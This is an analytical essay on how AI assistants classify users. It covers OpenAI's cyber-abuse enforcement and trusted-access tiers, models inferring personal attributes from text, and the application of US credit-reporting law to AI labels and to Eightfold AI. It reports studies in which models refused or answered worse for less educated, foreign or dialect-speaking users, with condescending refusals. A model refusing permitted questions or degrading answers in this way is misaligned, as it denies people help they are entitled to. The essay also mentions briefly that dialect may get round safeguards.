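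Another developer, sergeykomlev, had already appealed against a warning. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* describes their work on a tool to export their own customers' records. OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the prompt, rule or behaviour it objected to. The developer accepted the need for strong safeguards and mainly wanted to know how to continue normal work. Both developers' accounts are one-sided, and neither shows whether such warnings are usually wrong, but they do show how little information a person may have when contesting one.

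Users who do legitimate security work can apply for trusted access, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak. An individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. Approval is not automatic. OpenAI offers individuals the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models but not the newest ones. Those require Daybreak Red, a higher tier for approved organisations. Other safeguards remain in place.

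Daybreak may spare the teacher some future refusals, but unlike an appeal, it doesn't require anyone to reconsider the last one. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed identity check or give details of the checks behind the result.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised, called the fault "our error" and asked those users to apply again, without promising approval. Some of them may have been approved wrongly, which would explain the new check. But users who had qualified properly also had to reapply because of OpenAI's mistake.

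### What could a user prove?

The differences are easier to see side by side.

| | Suspected distress in ChatGPT | Suspected cyber misuse, mainly in Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | The content of a message, sometimes read with notes on earlier chats | The content of a request or reply, and recent activity on the account |
| Action | Another model replies; in serious cases OpenAI may alert another person | A delay, a block, a weaker model, a warning or a loss of access |
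| Notice | For routing, only if the user asks; for a trusted contact, before any alert | Usually an on-screen message, an error code or an email |
| Reasons | OpenAI explains the general policy but not the individual switch | Often just a broad category, such as cybersecurity risk |
| Way back | None described for routing, though it is temporary | Waiting, support, an appeal form or an application for trusted access |

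OpenAI is more open with suspected hackers than with users it thinks are upset, even though the worry that notice helps people evade a safeguard is surely stronger for hackers. One likely reason is that developers can spot a silent model switch in their logs or notice when it disrupts their work. Someone who receives an unexpectedly careful reply about her divorce has much less evidence of a switch.

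Neither group has proof comparable to the teacher's passport. A doctor's letter from last month would not show how a user felt when she sent a message on Tuesday evening, and a user in danger might also insist that she was fine. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, a reviewer could check whether the classifier had followed its rule, but might never find out whether its label was normatively correct.

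The reviewer can still read the conversation. If the teacher had asked about a pupil, the earlier messages might make that obvious. The trusted-contact alert reports that someone discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, which is easier to check than a claim about how that person feels. A careful reader can often tell whether they discussed it, and whether they were talking about themselves, a novel or somebody else's child.

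Documents are slightly more useful when an assistant suspects misuse. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which it applies to Daybreak, covers activities with both good and bad uses when a person carries them out with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission they have. A letter from the head teacher could show that the teacher had permission to test the homework website, but not what she meant to do with any security flaws she found.

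Her passport would not show that either. With it, OpenAI would know whom to hold responsible if she abused her access, and the security key would make it harder for someone else to use her account. Both precautions are sensible and may well deter some attackers. But they are evidence of who she is, and a verified user can have bad intentions. OpenAI therefore has some reason to keep monitoring people after approving them, even though honest users will sometimes have to explain themselves again.

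Occasionally a provider can avoid judging intent by applying the same limit to everyone. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI's new limits on detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks apply "regardless of a user's age", and Bot Mutiny adds that they also apply regardless of the user's reason for asking. A history teacher will get less detail than she would like, but she won't have to persuade anyone that she is not planning an attack. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for information that few people need. It would be a bad one for help with finding security holes in code, because everyone responsible for fixing the holes needs to find them.

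## Does the model itself guess who the user is, and do its answers change?

ChatGPT's age label and Codex's misuse flags come from systems that OpenAI built for those purposes. A language model can pick up signs that a user is a teacher, a woman or a resident of Melbourne without such a system, because it learned from its training text what different kinds of people tend to write. Strong evidence shows that models can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. It is less clear how much their answers then change, and for which users.

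### How ordinary text gives people away

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a writer who complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, crowds at the mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also recalls coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening ceremony of the Asian Games.

The writer never states a city or an age, but Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha, and the other details fit the Gulf. The sentence about the Asian Games gives a year and a stage of life, which together limit the writer's possible age. The paper's estimate is roughly 28 to 33, which is narrower than the clue allows, since a child who was seven at the time could also have been coming home from school and would be about 23 in 2026. A model that gives such a range is partly relying on what is typical, so it will be wrong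 about some people.

Education can be even easier to infer. In one text from the survey in *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), the writer says that an MBA "felt right", which reveals a master's degree. In another, someone who has just turned 30 says that "folks respected me driving them around more", which suggests that they drive a taxi. A model can reasonably guess income from a job, an age and a city, though any mistake about the job will also affect the income estimate.

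### How accurate are the guesses?

The best-known measurement comes from *Beyond Memorization* (2023), in which Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled the writers' attributes by hand. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched the labels with its first guess 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and less well on age (78.3%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). After commercial software removed places, dates, ages and similar details, GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because local slang and other indirect clues remained.

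However, the researchers could label only what they could work out from the profiles, and they left out labels they were unsure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader about people who had already revealed something about themselves. GPT-4 would presumably do worse on a random user who had revealed very little.

An assistant with a memory can draw on more information than a few comments. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, had a language model play 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. Each simulated user had 80 sessions with an assistant. The system always kept summaries of the sessions, but the assistant could consult them during conversations in only half the runs. At the end, a model read all the summaries and guessed the attributes. It got 56% to 65% of them right when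 the assistant had used its memory and 50% to 57% when it had not, depending on which of four models the researchers used. Stronger models recovered up to 70% from the same records.

These percentages are lower than GPT-4's in 2023, but that does not mean models have become worse at inferring who users are. The 24 attributes range from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user has a disability, to a choice among more than 200 places, and the users were not chosen because they had revealed these attributes. The gap between the two kinds of run is more informative, and it generally grew with the number of sessions.

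The gap arose because the assistant brought earlier information back into the conversation. If its notes suggested that a user worked shifts, a later reply might assume this was true. The user would then confirm it, add a detail or leave it uncorrected, and the next summary would record it again. More than a third of the replies written with memory carried forward something from an earlier session.

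Users had no good way out of this loop. They could correct a wrong guess only by revealing the right answer, and declining to discuss the subject did not help much either. When users who were avoiding personal details would not talk about health insurance, the next guess was more likely to be that they had none. This made the guesses more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for everyone else. An instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes, which the provider would have to give the assistant, reduced the accuracy of the guesses to about the level without memory and kept most of the benefit to users.

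Most of this evidence comes from conversations with users simulated by models, who may behave differently from real users. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 sessions and were told not to state any of eight attributes directly. The system still got three to six of the eight attributes right for every participant. For seven of them, it got at least one attribute right that they did not remember stating. Eight people are too few to give a reliable rate.

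Real conversations also produce more mistakes than synthetic ones. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked people to check 1,983 attributes that a model had extracted, and the checkers found problems with an additional 22% of those from real conversations. Among the doubtful cases, the most common fault was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In another case, the model credited a user with five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. A model could similarly mistake the teacher for a 15-year-old when she pastes in a pupil's essay about turning 15.

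### Can users see it coming?

People mostly can't tell what a text gives away to an AI system, according to a survey by Wang and colleagues. They showed 240 American adults short texts, each revealing one of eight attributes, and asked which ones an AI system could infer. On average, participants identified the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). The researchers found no sign that frequent chatbot users did better.

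The participants then tried to rewrite the texts so that a model could no longer make the inference, and succeeded in 28% of cases. Most paraphrased, which tends to leave the clue in place. For example, one person deleted "career-wise" from the sentence about the MBA but kept "MBA". Making the text vaguer worked more often. ChatGPT succeeded at the same task half the time.

The texts were synthetic comments, and people may be better judges of what their own messages reveal. But the participants knew there was something to find, whereas the teacher is thinking about her lesson. Even if she knew exactly what her messages would reveal, it would be of limited use, since she can hardly ask for help marking 30 essays without suggesting that she is a teacher.

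### Do the answers change?

Researchers test whether identity affects an answer by keeping the question the same and changing only who appears to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography before multiple-choice questions and compared the results with those for the questions alone. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly in one of their experiments.

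| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points with the less educated Iranian's biography, while GPT-4's barely changed. Llama did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so the extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy. In the main experiment, all three models did significantly worse on a second set of questions, about common misconceptions, when the biography described a less educated or non-native English speaker.

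Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It would not tell a user described as a Russian villager which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when there was no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. The villager's biography, which mentioned fishing, folk music and old cars, was close to a caricature, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the results.

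Most people don't introduce themselves this way, but their writing may reveal something similar. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) asked 12 models to describe the writers of texts in African American English and standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am". GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with words such as "suspicious" and "aggressive", although it chose "passionate" and "intelligent" when asked explicitly about African Americans. The models also assigned speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them or sentence them to death.

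In those experiments, the models judged someone whose words they were shown. The results are alarming for any employer who screens applicants with a language model, but they do not show that the models give worse answers to people who ask their own questions in the dialect.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary use by taking opening messages from real conversations and generating new replies as if the user had a different name. It found no statistically significant difference in quality between replies to men's and women's names, or between replies to names associated with different races. Another model, used as a judge, found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs. The rate was above 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but other models stayed below 1% on every task.

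This is fairly reassuring about names but less so about identity in general, because the study kept the message the same and so could not detect bias triggered by how people write.

### What have newer studies found?

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 on subjects including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. In some applications, the models changed their responses on more than half of the questions when the user appeared to be Black rather than white, or female rather than male. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in the styles of different personas. Of 14 personas with poor results, nine had not finished high school and four were elderly. Bad spelling cannot explain this pattern, because the rewritten questions used correct grammar and common words throughout.

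The biographies in the 2024 experiments often mixed what users said about themselves with how they wrote. For example, a Texan who said he had little schooling also wrote in dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested these cues separately. They asked two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen never refused, but Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. Most of this gap disappeared when the request was in African American English and didn't state the user's race.

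Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets round the model's safeguards, but their own counts suggest a duller explanation. The requests in dialect came without a biography, and so did a plain request in standard English. Gemma gave 116 evasive replies to African American English, such as asking for the full prompt, and 95 to the plain request. It gave 630 when the user said he was Black and 848 in total when he said he was white or Singaporean. Leaving out the biography may account for most of the improvement. (Singlish, the English of Singapore, did even better, with 16.)

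Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied fluency without mentioning identity. They translated Chinese users' requests for help with writing into English of varying quality and gave a sample to 34 models that anyone can download. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling, on a four-point scale was associated with a reply 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but their replies tended to share a request's weak organisation or limited vocabulary.

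A model graded those replies, and its scores matched human ones only moderately well. The effect of any one aspect of fluency is also modest, although someone who struggles with English may be weak in several. These users often ask for help because they want a better text than they could write themselves.

None of these four studies tested the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the commercial models from 2024 differed a good deal from one another. It would therefore be unwise to assume that today's Claude still talks down to Russian villagers, or that it treats everyone alike. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a November paper on eating disorders, calls the evidence on subtle cues mixed and notes that switching between names and explicit labels can change both the size and the direction of a measured bias.

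### When is a different answer a worse one?

Some changes are useful. The right dose of a medicine can depend on a patient's age, and a beginner may want a simpler explanation than an expert. A person recovering from an eating disorder may need a more careful answer about calories than a bodybuilder. So the finding that a model changed half its answers does not show how many of those changes did harm.

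Questions with one correct answer provide the clearest evidence. A model can explain a bar chart in simpler words to somebody who left school early, but there's no good reason for it to choose the wrong option or refuse to answer. By that standard, Claude gave worse service in the 2024 experiment. Similarly, if two people have the same income and household, and the benefit rules do not mention race, their race should not affect what the assistant tells them about eligibility.

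For open-ended requests, researchers have to ask people which answer they prefer. When Zhang and colleagues compared personalised and generic replies this way, people judged the personalised version no better in 54.6% of cases. Models acting as judges gave personalised replies inflated scores, so a company that relies on automated grading could wrongly conclude that personalisation was helping its users. Models also rated 20% to 40% more attributes as relevant to a request than people did. The teacher may be happy for an assistant to take her job into account when she plans a lesson, but irritated when it does the same for her holiday.

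Eloundou and colleagues set out a case that adapting to demographic cues in some contexts could make the average user better off. The case against adapting is that names do not reliably reveal who somebody is. Both can be true, because if most people with a certain name prefer one kind of answer, adapting to the name helps them at the expense of the others. This seems acceptable for restaurant suggestions, where a poor guess does little harm and the user can ask again. It is much harder to defend for medical advice, because a user who gets a worse answer may not realise she should ask again.

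### Why is this so hard to contest?

The teacher can see her age category in her settings, and a developer may find the name of a substitute model in a log. But if a language model gives the teacher a less detailed answer because of how she writes, there may be no label to remove, and nobody may have decided to treat her differently at any point. Freiesleben and colleagues test whether a decision was epistemically correct by comparing a probability with a threshold, but the provider may not have a probability or a threshold in this case.

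She also has no comparison answer, though she could try to get one by asking the same question in a new chat under a different name. But chatbots often give different replies to identical requests. Eloundou and colleagues tested a request for "5" projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes chose education and sometimes engineering, and the name only changed how often it chose each. When they replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

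A single comparison therefore proves almost nothing. Suppose a model gives a simplified answer to 50% of requests from one group and to 55% of the same requests from another (these rates are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of replies she would need from each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

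A provider can run such a test easily. OpenAI ran one across millions of private conversations, so outsiders cannot reproduce its results directly. Even a well-established difference between groups would not show whether it had affected the answer the teacher got on Tuesday.

Asking the assistant what it has assumed about a user may not reveal its actual assumptions. GPT-4 described African Americans in flattering terms when asked about them directly, but still associated their dialect with ugly stereotypes. The user also cannot inspect the model's activations herself.

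A model that mirrors a badly organised request can produce a badly organised reply without inferring anything about who wrote it. The user's complaint would then be about the quality of the service, and a right to correct inferences would not help her because there would be no inference to correct.

The teacher can still say that she is 30, teaches chemistry and wants a full answer. This will often work, but she has to suspect that something is missing and disclose facts she might prefer to keep private. Gemma's evasive replies suggest that, with some models, saying who she is could make the answer worse.

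## What does credit-reporting law give a person who is judged on a file?

When an American bank refuses someone a loan because of her credit report, it must tell her, name the company that supplied the report and explain that she can dispute it. The teacher gets no comparable notice when an assistant simplifies an answer because of how she writes. The bank's duties come from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, when private companies were keeping files on millions of people who had never seen them. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) recount in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that one company held files on 45 million people, with details of drinking, marital discord and adultery that came largely from neighbours.

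The Act divides responsibility among three kinds of company. Consumer reporting agencies, such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile files on people and sell reports based on those files. Furnishers, such as credit card companies and debt collectors, supply the information. Lenders, insurers and employers buy the reports and use them to decide about people. Suppose the teacher applies for a car loan, and her report lists an unpaid credit card that belongs to another woman with the same name.

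### Before the bank decides

Under section 1681b of Title 15 of the US Code, an agency may release a person's report only for certain purposes, including credit, insurance, employment and a transaction that the person started. An employer must also tell the person in a separate document that it intends to obtain a report, and get their written permission. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, the agency must also obtain certifications from employers who use its reports.

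Section 1681e(b) requires the agency to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". This is a duty to take care, so an agency that confuses two women with the same name has not necessarily broken the law, though it probably has if it never compares their dates of birth.

Section 1681k of the U.S. Code, *Public record information for employment purposes*, covers agencies that report arrests, lawsuits and similar records to employers. An agency must either tell the applicant at the time of the report and identify the employer, or keep strict procedures to make sure that the records are complete and up to date. A similar rule might suit an assistant provider that has good reasons not to tell users about a flag, by letting it stay silent if it meets a higher standard of accuracy.

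### What the notice contains

If the bank refuses the loan even partly because of the report, it has taken an adverse action, and section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires it to give the teacher:

- notice of the refusal;
- any credit score it used, with the range of possible scores, the key factors that lowered hers, the date of the score and the company that provided it;
- the agency's name, address and telephone number;
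- a statement that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it;
- notice of her right to a free copy of the report, which she has 60 days to request;
- notice of her right to dispute the report's accuracy or completeness with the agency.

Nothing on this list identifies the credit card. She mainly learns from the notice that a file exists, that it counted against her and where to find it.

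Section 1681b(b)(3) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to give a job applicant a copy of the report and a description of her rights before rejecting her because of it. This gives her some chance to correct a mistake while the job is still open, although the Act does not specify how long the employer must wait.

Sometimes the bank approves the loan but charges more because of the report. The teacher may not realize that anything went wrong, because she still got a loan. If her terms are materially worse than the best terms available to a substantial proportion of the bank's customers, section 1681m(h) generally requires the bank to tell her that it used a report to set them, and to give her the agency's details and any score it used. The bank does not have to send this notice if she applied for specific terms and received them.

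A weaker rule covers information from sources other than a reporting agency. If a bank refuses the teacher credit because of something her landlord told it, she has 60 days to ask in writing for the reasons, and the bank must then disclose the nature of the information. When it refuses her, the bank must also tell her that she can make this request.

These duties can be hard to enforce. A company has a defence if it maintained reasonable procedures to comply with section 1681m. Most courts have also read a 2003 amendment to mean that only government agencies can enforce the section, so the teacher probably could not sue a bank that sent her no notice.

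### The duty to give reasons

A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the bank to notify the teacher of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application (section 1691(d)). If it refuses her, it must also give her a statement of specific reasons or tell her that she can request one. These duties apply even if the bank never looked at a credit report.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that turns the teacher down cannot simply tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. It must give the principal reasons, and the official commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help. One standard reason is "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". If the bank gives that reason and she has never missed a payment, she knows what sort of mistake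 to look for in her file.

The bank has to give reasons that played a part in its decision. It cannot pick a plausible reason from a sample form if its model relied on something else. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor lowered her score, or give a counterfactual explanation of what would have changed the result.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees much of consumer lending, stated that the duty to give reasons also covers decisions made with complex algorithms, even when a lender cannot work out why its model rejected someone. A second circular, in 2023, addressed lenders that use unusual data. For example, if a card company cuts a customer's limit because of where she shops, giving "purchasing history" as the reason may be too vague.

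Federal guidance has become less dependable since then. In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2024 circular on scores for job applicants. But circulars only interpret the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons, whether or not the Bureau keeps its advice on algorithms in force.

### Opening the file and disputing an entry

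The teacher now asks the agency for her file. Section 1681g entitles her to all the information in it, its sources, and the names of those who obtained a report on her in the past year, or in the past two years if it was for employment. Under section 1681j, the copy is free if she asks within 60 days of the bank's notice.

However, section 1681g gives her a stronger right to see the facts in her file than the inferences drawn from them. The agency does not have to include credit scores "or any other risk scores or predictors" in this disclosure. She can obtain a credit score and its key factors under a separate provision, but the agency can withhold many other predictions about her.

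If a woman finds another woman's credit card in her credit file, she can dispute it under section 1681i. The credit-reporting agency must investigate free of charge, consider the relevant information she sends and pass it to the card company. Under section 1681s-2(b), the card company must then investigate, report back and, if it finds the entry is wrong, inform the other national agencies it gave the information to.

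| Step in the dispute | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| The agency tells the furnisher about the dispute | 5 business days |
| The agency finishes its investigation | 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time |
| The agency sends her the result | 5 business days after it finishes |
| The agency tells her that it has put a deleted entry back | 5 business days after it does so |

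If the entry turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or nobody can verify it, the agency must delete or modify it. The teacher therefore does not have to prove that the card belongs to someone else. If the card company has lost its records, the entry comes off her file, and the company can have it restored later only if it certifies that the information is complete and accurate.

The agency may reject a dispute as frivolous, but it has to tell her why. If it investigates and still sides with the card company, she can add a short statement to her file, and later reports must include the statement or a fair summary of it. If the agency deletes the entry, she can ask it to inform anyone who received a report in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for employment.

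The card company also has a general duty under section 1681s-2(a) not to report information that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate. The teacher can't sue the company for breaching this duty, but she can sue if it fails to investigate a dispute that the agency has forwarded. Filing a dispute with the agency therefore gives her rights against the card company that she didn't have before.

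Under section 1681n, a person can recover $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving financial loss, plus punitive damages. If the violation was only negligent, section 1681o lets her recover only her actual losses and legal costs.

### Does the procedure correct errors?

The Federal Trade Commission published a study of the accuracy of credit reports in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people review their reports from the three national agencies and dispute anything that looked wrong. About 26% found at least one possible error that could affect their credit score. After disputes, 21% of participants had at least one report changed, 13% had their score change, and about 5% had their score rise enough that they might have qualified for a cheaper car loan.

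About four in five people who filed disputes got some change, but this includes partial changes, and the researchers had helped them spot errors. In a 2015 follow-up, the Commission surveyed 121 people with unresolved disputes. Nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the information was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Some of them may have been mistaken about their own debts.

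Newer figures are harder to interpret. When Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had volunteers check their credit reports in 2024, 44% reported at least one mistake and 27% a serious one. People who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, so these percentages cannot show that reports have become less accurate since 2012. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the three national agencies reported giving relief in under 2% of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. Some complaints came in bulk from companies that promise to repair people's credit, but a fall that steep suggests that the agencies had also changed how they handled complaints.

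One weakness is that an agency can meet its duty to investigate with little actual checking. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused an agency of sending furnishers an automated form, adopting whatever they replied and ignoring other relevant information. Orrick (2025) reports that a federal court let the claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act proceed but dismissed two related claims of unfair practices because the Bureau had not adequately alleged substantial injury. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) reports that a court in California allowed amended claims against a credit reporting agency to continue in October 2025. That ruling was largely about whether the Bureau had sued in time, so it does not settle how thorough an investigation has to be.

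The Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows what can happen when the entry in the file is a guess. TransUnion offered lenders an alert, based only on first and last names, if a customer's name matched one on the government's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer received a report with the alert and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car instead.

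Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file. The company first sent a copy with a summary of his rights, but the copy left out the alert. It then sent a separate letter about the alert, without the summary. Someone who received both might not have realised that he could dispute the match. Comparing birth dates could have cleared many people before any lender saw the alert.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for TransUnion's careless matching. The majority compared the misleading alerts in the other 6,332 people's files to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. The Court also allowed only Ramirez to pursue the claims about the two mailings, because there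 was no evidence that the mailings had harmed anyone else.

TransUnion had argued that its alerts were literally true because they described people only as potential matches. The Court rejected this argument for people whose reports reached businesses. This seems right, because a dealer who sees "potential terrorist" is unlikely to wait for further research. Similarly, labelling an adult as only "possibly" under 18 is probably a weak defence for an assistant provider that restricts her account anyway.

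Ramirez could have disproved the match with his date of birth. A credit score doesn't correspond to any such fact about a person, but a company can still calculate it incorrectly. In 2022, a coding error caused Equifax to send lenders wrong scores for about three weeks. When consumers sued, Equifax argued that it could reasonably read the accuracy duty as not applying to scores. Duane Morris reports that the judge let the claim go ahead because the cases Equifax relied on involved scores that an agency had reported correctly. Equifax later agreed to pay $100 million, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*, so the lawsuit ended without a final decision on the question.

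The coding error made the scores epistemically wrong, in Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, because Equifax's own model should have produced different numbers. A borrower has a different complaint if her score was calculated correctly but she would have repaid the loan. The Act gives her little help with that complaint unless one of the facts behind the score is wrong.

### Is an assistant's label a consumer report?

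Almost everything described so far depends on there being a consumer report, which section 1681a(d) defines in three parts. A consumer reporting agency must communicate information. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. And somebody must use it, expect to use it or have collected it to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose that the Act authorises.

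OpenAI's conclusion that the teacher is under 18 clearly concerns a personal characteristic, but it is much less likely to meet the other two parts. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to third parties, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative. OpenAI makes the age estimate for its own use and applies it to its own service. The same is true when it routes a message to another model or delays a request in Codex.

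The Act also excludes reports that contain information only about "transactions or experiences between the consumer and the person making the report". Without this exclusion, a shop that told a bank how promptly a customer paid her bills might become a reporting agency. The exclusion would also cover some of what an assistant provider knows, such as when the teacher opened her account and whether she paid for it.

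The exclusion less clearly covers a conclusion drawn from her conversations. It is a fact about her dealings with OpenAI that she asked about self-harm on Monday, but a court could reasonably find that the conclusion that she is at risk goes beyond those dealings, because it is a claim about her life. The question would matter if a provider began selling such conclusions to insurers or employers. It rarely matters while the provider keeps them to itself, because there is no report to exclude.

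Adverse action covers more than refusals of credit, insurance and jobs. Section 1681a(k) also includes certain harmful decisions about a transaction that a consumer started or an account that she already has. Moving the teacher to a restricted version of ChatGPT might conceivably fit. But the bank has to send a notice only if it relied on a consumer report, so the broad definition would not help the teacher unless the decision about her also relied on one.

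Persona is a harder case, because it is a separate company that sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. A lawyer for Persona could argue that the teacher supplied the information herself and that checking it is very different from compiling a dossier. A lawyer for the teacher could reply that the Act mentions evaluating information as well as assembling it. Either way, a dispute with Persona would not affect OpenAI's own estimate.

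### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

A case in California may show how the Act applies to inferences one company makes for another. Eightfold AI sells hiring software to large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reported that two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold on 20 January 2026. They allege that the company acts as a consumer reporting agency without giving applicants the rights the Act requires.

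Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for several jobs, including two as a senior product manager, and got no interview. She argues that she should have been able to find out what score Eightfold gave her and object to it. She does not claim that she knows the score or that a better one would have got her a job.

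According to Kistler and Bhaumik, the software first compares the language of an applicant's profile with that of the job description. It then estimates features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles and her similarity to high-performing employees. It uses the outcomes of tens of millions of earlier applications to combine these features into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Employers can sort applicants by score, and the plaintiffs say people with low scores are often discarded before anyone reads their applications.

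If Eightfold had recorded the wrong university, Kistler could dispute it with her degree certificate, but she would find it much harder to dispute a prediction of her next job title. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software also labels people "team player" or "introvert". An applicant might disagree with such a label, but a furnisher could not settle the dispute by checking its records.

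The first argument for applying the Act to Eightfold is that the Act's text covers companies that "evaluate" information about people and does not mention any particular technology. The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which describes collecting professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub and drawing inferences about applicants' attitudes, intelligence and abilities. They also allege that Eightfold keeps an applicant's data and may use it to assess her for later jobs. If this is correct, Eightfold looks much like the companies that worried Congress in 1970.

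The plaintiffs found support in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular of October 2024. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) reports the circular's explanation that the Act often covers scores employers obtain from third parties. The circular also suggested that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could count as assembling or evaluating information. But Built In notes that the circular was among the guidance rescinded in 2025, so the plaintiffs now have to rely on the statute and any persuasive force the Bureau's reasoning still has.

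Eightfold replies that it supplies software, which employers use internally. In April it argued that the Act does not apply to software that analyses what applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a brief on 9 July, it denied that it compiles dossiers from third-party sources or sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). It has also said publicly that its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" (National Law Review).

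This argument has some merit. If PayPal's own recruiters ranked applicants in a spreadsheet, nobody would call the maker of the spreadsheet a reporting agency. But Eightfold's product, unlike a spreadsheet, comes with data about a billion other people's careers and a model trained to predict who will succeed. The comparison weakens as Eightfold contributes more of the judgement. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) similarly argues that subjective assessments and inferences look more like a consumer report than organised facts do.

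The two sides also disagree about what Eightfold does. Eightfold's account would be fairly persuasive if its software used only an applicant's CV and the employer's job description, but the plaintiffs have the better argument if it adds information from elsewhere and carries it from one employer to the next. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations, so Eightfold's denial that it compiles dossiers should carry little weight at this stage. Its legal argument about what counts as a reporting agency could still succeed.

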